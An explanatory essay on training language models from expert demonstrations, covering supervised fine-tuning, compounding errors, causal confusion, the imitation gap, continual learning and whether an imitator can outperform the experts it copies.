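# Expert Demonstrations and the Ceiling They Place on Learned Judgment

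## What is an expert demonstration dataset, and what does a model learn from it?

An expert demonstration dataset is a collection of tasks paired with records of how skilled people did them, such as a legal question with a lawyer's memo, a patient's chart with a doctor's discharge summary, or a mathematical problem with its worked solution. AI developers use these datasets to train language models, which are programs that take text and assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers hire people to write the examples, or collect them from work that users do anyway.

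A language model needs such examples because pretraining, the first phase of its training, teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives it a great deal of knowledge but no habit of answering questions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since quiz questions tend to come in lists.

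Imitation learning means training a model to act as an expert would. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve the word "demonstration" for a record of both the situation the expert faced and the action they took. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning for language models.

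It is easy to tell whether this training worked when a machine can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. This is much harder for judgment, meaning decisions whose quality people can assess but a machine cannot verify.

### The forms of expert data

Suppose a firm has 1,000 flawed data analyses written by an AI model, and statisticians have corrected each one. In one, a school district asked whether a tutoring programme had raised test scores. The model compared pupils who joined with pupils who did not, found a gap of eight points and concluded that the tutoring worked. But the pupils who joined had already been scoring higher. The statistician compared pupils with similar earlier scores, found a gap of two points, which was within the margin of error, and rewrote the conclusion.

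The case is invented, but real work can also look tidy and contain hidden flaws. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models on preparing survey data for analysis. The weakest model wrote scripts that ran without warnings and produced plausible-looking data, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset exposed the errors. The tutoring analysis has no correct dataset to check against, because which pupils to compare is a matter of judgment.

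Statisticians could record what they know about it in several forms.

| Form | What the record holds | The tutoring analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The task and an expert's finished work | The district's question and data, then the statistician's analysis |
| Correction | The task, a flawed piece of work and the expert's repair | The question and data, the draft with the eight-point gap, and the version with the two-point gap |
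| Preference | Two answers and the expert's choice | Drafts A and B, with the note that B is better |
| Rubric | The expert's list of criteria for scoring any answer | Compares pupils with similar earlier scores: +5. Reports a margin of error: +2. Claims without grounds that tutoring caused the gain: −4 |

A correction contains the most information, and a developer can convert it into other forms. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a triple $(x, y, y')$ of the context, the model's response and the user's edited version. Training on $y'$ alone treats the edited version as a demonstration. Ranking $y'$ above $y$ gives a preference. Counting how much text the user changed gives a penalty for the model to reduce. Each conversion loses some information. The first assumes that the edited version is good enough to imitate, although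 the user may have only partly fixed a bad draft. The penalty doesn't reflect how much an edit matters, since a statistician who replaces "caused" with "accompanied" changes the whole finding with one word.

A demonstration can also be converted into a comparison. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a demonstration by a perfectly rational expert as implying that the chosen course of action is at least as good as any alternative. A correction implies only that the corrected version is better than one particular draft, but it also shows where that draft went wrong.

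Real corrections are messier than the tutoring example. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied doctors' edits to notes that an AI product had drafted from 30,000 patient visits. Some edits fixed errors or filled gaps, some shortened the text or changed how confident it sounded, and some only reflected the doctor's layout preferences. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change based on information the model never had. A statistician would make the same kind of correction if she called the district and learned that two schools had made tutoring compulsory. A model trained on such corrections may learn to assert facts it cannot know.

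Preferences and rubrics record an expert's assessment of work instead of the work itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) favours rubrics over a single unexplained score because a rubric gives a reason for every point. But a rubric can only reward what its writer anticipated. A preference can reflect qualities that the expert recognises but could not list, although it doesn't record the expert's reasons. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed the same 30 legal tasks both ways, using answers that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers' choices between pairs recovered the intended order far better than their rubric scores did (mean rank correlation 0.908 against 0.150, where 1 is perfect agreement) and took less than half the time. The three levels came from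 varying the model's instructions, so the gap might narrow with other rubrics or with differences in quality that arise naturally.

### What one training step changes

SFT needs only the task and the expert's text. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write out the quantity that training reduces, the loss. For one example it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

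Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the expert's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the expert wrote before it, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that token, and $\theta$ is the model's current parameters (its adjustable numbers). A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss over all the examples.

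At one point in the repaired analysis, the statistician has written "we compare pupils with similar" and the next word is "earlier". The model might give "earlier" a probability of 5% and "ages" 40%. The training program calculates, for every parameter, whether raising or lowering it would make "earlier" more likely. It does the same for all the other tokens in the answer, then moves every parameter slightly in the combined direction. Afterwards, "earlier" might have a probability of 6%, with slightly less left for the other words. The statistician's reason for the choice affects this step only if the statistician wrote it down, and the few words that settle whom to compare count the same as an equal number of words in headings and pleasantries.

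Because every prediction depends on the same parameters, a step on one example also shifts the model's answers to others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula, from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, for the change at another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The step size is $\eta$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the update signal from the gap between the model's prediction and the expert's token, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the signal into changed probabilities at $x'$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that $\mathcal{K}$ stays fairly stable during training. If so, the similarities a model learned in pretraining largely determine which other prompts a repair affects. For example, a model that groups analyses by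 the bias in their data will apply the tutoring lesson to a drug trial with the same bias, while one that groups them by layout will apply it to any analysis with the same headings.

Some demonstrations include a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer. In the tutoring case, the expert might first ask in writing who chose to join and how they were scoring before. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this text can affect the answer as well as help the reader. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing intermediate steps lets it do more computation on a harder problem. If the demonstrations leave out these steps, the dataset contains the adjusted comparison but not the check that prompted it.

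Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several analyses of the tutoring data, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the tokens of the better-scoring attempts more likely. Verma turned to RL after fine-tuning a model on thousands of records of people using a search engine, who searched again when their first results were inadequate. The fine-tuned model wrote tidy queries, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. RL can penalise that answer if there is a way to identify it as bad. Programs did the checking in Verma's tasks, but for judgment the score has to come from preferences or rubrics, and it inherits any errors in them.

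### What counts as having learned the task

Whether a model trained on the 1,000 repairs understands statistics or merely imitates statisticians depends on what "understands" means. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, observes that researchers seldom define "understanding" precisely enough to argue about it, and instead argue about things they can test, such as whether a model generalises or memorises. Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe an assumption behind much of this testing, which is that a model that has truly learned a task can also do it in settings unlike its training. This gives a working definition: a model understands a task to the extent that its performance holds when the content, wording or domain changes.

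Changing the wording of the tutoring question should not change the answer. A change of domain might involve a hospital that compares patients who chose a treatment with patients who did not. Changes of content need the most care, because some new cases should call for a different repair. If the only scores on file date from halfway through the programme, adjusting for them would remove part of the effect the district wants to measure. A model that has learned to adjust for any available score will do so anyway, and the result will look professional.

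Cases unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) distinguishes changes of task, length and format. Hupkes and colleagues recount that the older practice was to split one collection at random into training and test sets. If the firm held back 100 of its 1,000 repairs at random, they would have the same clients, house style and common flaws as the other 900, so a high score on them would be weak evidence of how well the model would handle the hospital. A case missing from the 1,000 isn't necessarily new to the model, either. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model may have seen thousands of similar problems in pretraining, in which case familiar patterns can be enough to solve one more.

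*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested whether models had memorised the wording of exam questions by paraphrasing the questions and, separately, replacing the key names with descriptions. A model that knows the subject should do equally well on the original questions and both rewritten versions.

A model's answers vary between attempts, so testing it once per question can be misleading. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that is right one time in five has a pass@10 of 89%. A high pass@10 is useful when a program can pick out the correct attempt, but with data analyses, a statistician would have to find the good one among ten.

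*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the opposite standard, measuring how often every attempt is correct. It contains 136 families of four closely related questions that are easy for people, and each model attempts every question four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all sixteen attempts in a family had to be correct. A high single-try score can therefore hide inconsistency, although the 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use, because the researchers selected questions that at least one model sometimes failed.

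### Three ceilings

A ceiling is the highest performance a training method can reach, and it means little unless we say whose performance we are comparing it with. Suppose three statisticians made the repairs and were right in 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, for an average of 70%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right in 97.6% of cases ($1 - 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.2$), which is one way to measure what they know together. A model that is right in 75% of cases does better than the average expert but worse than the best, while a model at 85% does better than all three but is still far below their combined 97.6%.

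Even 97.6% may understate the pool's ability, since experts can also combine what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer who work out together whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, which neither could do alone.

A model that perfectly copies several experts reaches only the lowest of these ceilings, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove in *Transcendence* (2024). If each of $k$ experts is equally likely to have handled any given case, the model that minimises the loss reproduces their mixture, $\bar f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i f_i$. Its expected score is then the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. In the example, the model scores 70%.

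The proof assumes that the model draws its answers at the probabilities it learned. A setting called sampling temperature can change that. At temperature 1, an option with a learned probability of 50% comes up half the time. Lower temperatures favour the most likely option, and near zero the model always chooses it.

### The argument that an imitator can at best equal its teacher

Verma states the common view that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis agree that imitation learning generally does not aim to outperform the expert, though they list methods that try. The limit follows from the loss, which measures only agreement with the expert's tokens, so a decision better than the expert's counts as an error. If a statistician wrongly discards unusual data points in one analysis out of ten, the model with the lowest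 loss also does so in one out of ten.

The argument is sound if the demonstrations come from a single expert and the model has no other source of knowledge or feedback. But the 1,000 repairs came from several experts, so "as good as the demonstrator" could refer to any of the three ceilings. A language model's pretraining data also usually includes a good deal of text about statistics, and the model may later be trained with RL.

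It also assumes that the model copies the expert perfectly, making each choice, including the mistakes, exactly as often as the expert does. A model could outperform the expert if it makes fewer of those mistakes, but it will do worse if it loses some of the expert's skill.

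## Why can a model that imitates experts do worse than they do?

A model can predict an expert's recorded decisions almost perfectly and still perform worse than the expert. The recordings contain only the situations that the expert's own decisions led to, and often only part of what the expert knew. When the model is deployed, its own decisions may lead to different situations, and it can use only the information available to it.

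### How small errors compound

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learns to steer a car in a video game. A person drives round the track while a program records the screen images and steering angles, and the model learns to predict the angle from the image. Its predictions are accurate even on images held back from training. But when the model steers, it fails three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recording fixes this. A good driver stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain very few images from the edge. Once a small error takes the car towards the edge, the images are unlike those the model trained on, and it is more likely to make another error.

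The same thing can happen in writing. A language model chooses each token after reading everything before it, including its own mistakes. If it drops the wrong pupils at the start of the tutoring analysis, every later paragraph continues an analysis that no statistician in the training data would have written.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step can cost at most 1. On the expert's own recordings, the imitator disagrees with the expert at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon_t$, and the average of these rates is $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in a situation that the expert would also have reached, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. The recordings reveal nothing about how the imitator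 behaves after that. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs $T-t+1$ including the first mistake. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

Take an error rate of 0.01 and a task of 100 steps. If errors did not compound, the imitator would make one mistake on average. The bound is 100 mistakes, one for every step, so it guarantees nothing. An imitator can do this badly if, on the recordings, it always gets the first decision wrong and all the others right. Its error rate there is only one in 100, but when it performs the task itself, the first mistake always takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it can get every later decision wrong too.

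Less extreme cases are still costly. If the risk is 1% at every step and the imitator never recovers from a mistake, it gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a result from earlier work by Kääriäinen for a milder case, in which each output depends on the one before and a second slip can cancel the first. Adding up the chance of being wrong at each step gives the expected number of mistakes:

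$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

With the same numbers, this comes to about 29 mistakes.

How much harm a mistake does depends on how easily the expert could recover from it. Ross and colleagues prove that if a single wrong action would add at most $u$ to the expert's total loss, the imitator's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u = 1$, the bound in the example falls back to a single mistake. But $\epsilon$ here is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself gets into, so the bound is useful only for a model that has learned what to do in them. DAgger, their method for teaching this, has the expert label those situations with the action to take, and Bagnell reports that it cut the failures in the driving game to almost none.

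### When the length of the task stops mattering

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how many demonstrations an imitator needs, and find that the length of the task can drop out of the answer. Their result is for the log loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then

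$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is how much less reward the imitator $\hat\pi$ earns than the expert $\pi^\star$. On the right, $R$ is the most reward that can be earned on a whole task, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that training can select from, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails; $T$ does not appear in the formula.

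The proof uses whole sequences instead of single steps. The total log loss over a demonstration is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole demonstration, so training favours models that make that sequence likely. The imitator and the expert face the same situations until the imitator first departs from the expert, so the share of tasks with any departure is the same whether we follow the expert's path or the imitator's. The loss on any one task is at most $R$. A model that departs from the expert in 1% of analyses therefore loses at most 1% of $R$ on average, however many steps each analysis has.

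This is consistent with the older bound. An imitator with an independent 1% chance of departing from the expert at each of 100 steps will do so in 63% of tasks, so it has learned rather little by the newer standard.

The result depends on several conditions, and language models meet some of them. One is that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that a longer task doesn't mean more to learn. The total reward must also stay bounded as tasks get longer, which is reasonable if a client judges the finished analysis once. If every step can earn or lose a point, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to the task's length, though still not with its square.

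If the expert's choices vary at random, the guaranteed loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so four times as many demonstrations only halve it. If every step also carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. A dataset pooled from several statisticians will usually look as if it came from one inconsistent expert.

The hardest condition to meet is that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by using a neural network as the expert and giving the imitator the same design. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task on a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, but the network needed to represent the expert also became more complex with length. Nobody can check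 the condition for a human expert. If it fails, the part of the expert's behaviour that the model can't represent may cause a larger shortfall on longer tasks, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

That is also where consulting the expert during training should help most. Foster and colleagues prove that when the model can represent the expert and shares its parameters across steps, no interactive method does better in general than ordinary cloning. They then construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move takes a great many demonstrations to copy, but any mistake in it is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that can ask the expert about its own mistakes learns the repair instead of copying the first move.

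*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general result. A learner could copy the expert's policy or learn the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each possible action if the expert took over afterwards. The value function can be much simpler. For example, a statistician may have elaborate habits about the order in which she reports her results. A model that copies her policy has to learn them all, while the value function only has to reflect that the different orders are equally good.

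An algorithm called OVI succeeds whenever the learner can represent the value function and can ask the expert about situations the learner has reached itself. Recordings of the expert alone provably can't achieve this in general, because the number needed grows with the complexity of the expert's policy or with the number of possible situations. In tests on standard simulated tasks, OVI did better than behaviour cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The expert in these tests was a small network that could answer any number of questions, so they don't show how much a learner would gain from a human expert's time.

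### Cues that accompany a decision without causing it

A model can also learn to predict the expert's decisions from the wrong evidence. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When this model drives, it doesn't brake, because it relies on a light that only comes on after it brakes. An identical model with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the road, and drives well.

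The confusion arises because each moment in a recording depends on the one before. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, and the earlier braking also switched on the light. The light is therefore correlated with the driver's next action throughout the recordings, including any that developers hold back for testing. The correlation breaks down only when the model takes over and its own actions control the light.

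To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on several simulated tasks, with and without a record of the previous action. In the Atari games, this record was a small symbol on the screen. In Pong, the imitator that saw the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better than the one that didn't, but scored fewer points when it played. Across the tasks, imitators given the record needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did.

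"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports the same pattern in driving results published by Wang and colleagues. Both models in that study learned to drive in a realistic video game, but only one was given its car's recent path.

| Measure | With the car's history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
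| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with the history predicted the driver's actions more accurately but crashed about twice as often. A developer who chose between the two models by their scores on held-out demonstrations would have picked the worse one.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common form of the problem, in which an imitator learns to repeat its previous action. A model trained on written analyses can learn a similar shortcut. Suppose the statisticians do their calculations first but put a summary at the top of the page. During training, the model can predict the conclusion at the bottom by copying the summary. When it writes its own analysis, it has to write the summary before it has analysed anything, and if it has learned to copy, its conclusion will repeat that first guess.

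We can test whether a cue matters to the expert by changing it and seeing whether the expert's decision changes. De Haan and colleagues base a remedy on this test. They train one network that can act on any subset of the possible cues, so it contains a separate policy for each theory of what the expert responds to. They then look for situations where these policies disagree and ask the expert what to do. If the expert isn't available, they let the policies act and compare their scores. Asking the expert required far fewer questions than DAgger, but the approach assumes that the cues can be separated, which is easier for a dashboard light than for the tone of a client's letter.

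Later remedies use other kinds of evidence. *GABRIL* (2025), for instance, records where human demonstrators look and uses this to direct the model's attention. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) finds that each instance of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or consultation with the expert during training, which is resource-intensive. It also finds that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another. Its recent examples of the problem include general-purpose robot models that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore the instruction.

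The same paper notes a dispute over whether causal confusion is a separate problem. Some researchers attribute these failures to the shift in situations that also drives compounding errors. The two problems overlap, since a false cue does no harm until the situations change. But the distinction is useful in practice, because if a model fails only from lack of experience with unusual situations, giving it more information about each situation should not make it worse, and in these experiments it did.

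### Information that only the expert had

Sometimes the model can't observe what the expert's decision is based on. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, describe a robot that learns to pick fruit from human demonstrations. People reach for a fruit that looks ripe, and leave it on the branch if it feels too hard. The robot has a camera but no sense of touch, so if it copies them, it picks a lot of unripe fruit. It would do better to turn each doubtful fruit to see every side, but nobody demonstrates this because people can feel whether the fruit is ripe.

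Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, define the imitation gap as the difference between what the teacher does and what the student learns. Vuorio and colleagues use a version of a classic puzzle to show how large this gap can be. There are two doors, one with gold behind it and the other with a tiger. Finding the gold earns 10 points, and finding the tiger loses 100. Listening at the doors loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is.

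The expert already knows where the tiger is, so the expert opens the right door every time and never listens. In the recordings, the expert opens each door about half the time, for no reason that the imitator can see. The imitator therefore learns to choose at random. Ignoring a small discount for delay, its average score is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-100) = -45$$

while an agent that listens first scores $10 - 1 = 9$. More demonstrations would not help, since choosing at random is the exact solution to the imitation problem. Weihs and colleagues prove this in general. Among all the situations that look the same to the student, the student learns the average of what the teacher does:

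$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

Here $S$ is the full situation and $f(S)$ is the part the student can observe. The averaging is like averaging over several experts, but it happens even with one perfectly consistent expert.

Further training on rewards doesn't always repair the damage. In another puzzle by Weihs and colleagues, opening one door earns 1 point but requires a long code. Three other doors are unlocked, of which one earns 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each. The teacher knows which unlocked door is good and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to choose among the three at random and scores $-2/3$ on average. Without the teacher's knowledge, its best option is to learn the code and score 1. If the student then switches to RL, it first has to unlearn its preference for the unlocked doors and then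 find the code by chance, so it would have been better off without the demonstrations. The method Weihs and colleagues propose imitates the teacher only in situations where the student can reproduce the teacher's choices, and relies on rewards elsewhere.

Vuorio and colleagues propose a three-phase method that doesn't require the agent to observe rewards. The first phase uses the demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over the expert's goals, which in the puzzle are to reach the gold and avoid the tiger. The demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening, because the expert never listened, so in the second phase the designers supply a range of plausible penalties. The third phase computes the best policy for an agent that has these goals and penalties but doesn't know where the tiger is. Such an agent listens when it is unsure and otherwise goes straight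 to the gold.

The designers' estimate of the penalty need not be precise. In the puzzle, listening once and then opening the right door beats guessing as long as the penalty for listening is less than 55 points. But the method also needs a simulator for the agent to practise in, experts who act optimally on what they know, and an advance list of the features the reward could depend on. Nobody has these for legal memos or data analyses. It is easier to transfer the underlying idea, which is to learn the expert's aim from the demonstrations and let the model pursue it with the information it has.

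In the tutoring case, the statistician telephoned the district and learned that two schools had made tutoring compulsory, but the dataset doesn't include the call. If it had included her question and the district's answer, a model could have learned from it to ask. The gap between the model and the expert therefore comes partly from how people record expert work. It is harder to close when the expert already knows the answer from years of dealing with the client and has no reason to ask.

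Giving the model more information instead can bring back causal confusion. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Bagnell suggested adding memory, but in the driving study, the model with a record of its recent past had more collisions. A longer history contains both facts that the expert used, such as where the last tree was, and traces of what the expert had just done, and the training loss doesn't separate them.

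### Experts go on learning

The statistician who repaired the tutoring analysis will probably be better at her job next year. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability by default, so a language model will not remember what a user taught it in a previous conversation.

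In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitating someone who can keep learning can't give a model the same ability. His example is a program that learns to play an Atari game by trial and error, changing its parameters as it goes. Suppose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trains on a record of the program's progress from random moves to good play. The developers then freeze the transformer's parameters and let it play on. Byrnes expects the transformer to stop improving, whereas the original program would continue to improve over the next ten million moves.

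His reason is that the program improved by changing its parameters, which the transformer can no longer do. It would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing its input. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator, able to consider every possible computer program, would discover the learning rule and run it, but a transformer can represent far fewer possibilities. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will learn over millions of steps is to run it, and a developer who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

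This means that a model may imitate a statistician as she is today, or as she would be after a month's course in a subject that the training data covers, but it could not imitate the years in which she develops a new method. Byrnes allows that models might match what people learn in about a minute, since there is evidence that a network's activations can mimic a few steps of training.

Byrnes doubts that a model can make up for fixed parameters by keeping notes, as many people would suggest it can. He imagines removing everything about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data, then giving the model several linear algebra textbooks as input and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices.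 A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, and he doubts that there are enough layers to develop so many new ideas that depend on one another. It starts the next token with the same parameters, and any notes it has made are just more text that it can't understand. A human student also starts out confused, but her brain changes as she studies.

Critics responded to the point about notes by arguing that a chain of thought escapes the limit on layers, since each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, and build the next idea on it. The internal representations it stores for those words would then work much like changed parameters. The critics conceded that models at the time were bad at this, but thought RL on long tasks could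 train them to do it. One critic added that a model may not need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, because existing fields already supply most of the concepts.

The critics are right that a model with a long enough notepad can in principle carry out any computation, and Byrnes agrees. They disagree about whether it can do so efficiently enough to be useful. That depends on whether any set of notes could make a wholly new concept usable within the processing of one token, and neither side has settled this. Byrnes said at the time of the exchange that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. He also argued from the behaviour of existing models, such as their difficulties with unusual private codebases, but such evidence quickly goes out of date and the behaviour could have other explanations.

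A few experiments address the narrower question of whether imitation can teach a network how to learn. Some researchers have trained transformers on the full training histories of game-playing programs, and report that the transformers then improve faster than the programs did. Byrnes objects that a student who has watched someone beat a game will also beat it quickly, without having learned how to learn. He suggests cutting off the histories while the programs are still improving, then checking whether the transformers go on to beat the best score they have seen.

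One critic came closer to a demonstration, with a small network that imitated a standard strategy for finding the best of several slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning until step 100. This shows that a network with frozen parameters can keep applying a learning rule for longer than its training examples lasted. But this rule needs little more than a running tally for each machine, which is much simpler than building new concepts on top of one another.

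In other replies, the model's parameters are no longer frozen. For example, developers could regularly fine-tune a model on its own best work. Byrnes accepts that this would count as continual learning but doubts that it would produce new concepts. The model would also no longer be imitating an expert.

The argument is therefore stronger against imitation than against notes. Demonstrations record what experts did with the knowledge they had at the time, and the training loss doesn't reward a model for improving afterwards. How much notes can make up for this probably depends on what there is to learn. If the statistician discovers that a district enters absent pupils as zeros, a one-line note will let a model account for this, because it already has the concepts it needs. If she develops a new way of deciding which pupils to compare, the model may need to see it used many times in training.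 Her firm can collect new repairs each year and retrain the model, which will keep it close behind its experts as long as they keep supplying repairs.

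## Can a model that imitates experts do better than all of them?

A copy of an expert can outperform the expert if what it fails to copy is mostly error. Psychologists tested this decades before language models existed. They fitted a weighted sum to an expert's past judgments, without using any information about how the cases turned out, and then checked whether the sum or the expert predicted the outcomes better. They called this method bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name.

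### Replacing an expert with a formula

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) applied the method to 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights that brought the weighted sum of these scores closest to that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, psychosis or neurosis, in this step.

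Goldberg found that 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical psychologist's formula | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
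| Most accurate formula | 0.43 |
| Best possible weights, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The typical gain was small, but it did not require many ratings. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to ratings of only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, 72% still beat the psychologists they imitated. The most accurate formula, which imitated the third most accurate psychologist, beat all 29 psychologists, but nobody could have picked it out without knowing the diagnoses.

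Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same questionnaire differently from one day to the next, and this random variation can only lower accuracy. A formula always gives the same scores the same rating, but it also discards anything valid in the psychologist's thinking that a weighted sum can't express.

### What the formula keeps and what it loses

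The lens model, a framework that grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, separates these two effects. It treats the expert's judgment and the true outcome as two quantities that both depend on the same cues, such as the 11 scores. The expert's accuracy is then

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$ is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
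- $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgments. It falls if the expert is inconsistent, combines cues in more complicated ways or uses information that is not among them.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if the expert gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
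- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert tends to be right when departing from the formula.

The formula always agrees with itself, so its $R_s$ is 1, the second term disappears, and its accuracy is $G R_e$.

Take an expert with $G = 0.8$, $R_e = 0.7$ and $R_s = 0.75$. If $C = 0$, the expert scores $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.42$ and the formula scores $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. The formula wins by applying the expert's own weights without wavering. Now suppose that $C = 0.4$, perhaps because the expert notices a remark in the client's letter that nobody recorded as a cue. The expert's score becomes

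$$0.42 + 0.4 \times 0.714 \times 0.661 \approx 0.61$$

while the formula stays at 0.56, because it misses this valid knowledge. The two are level when $C$ is about 0.30.

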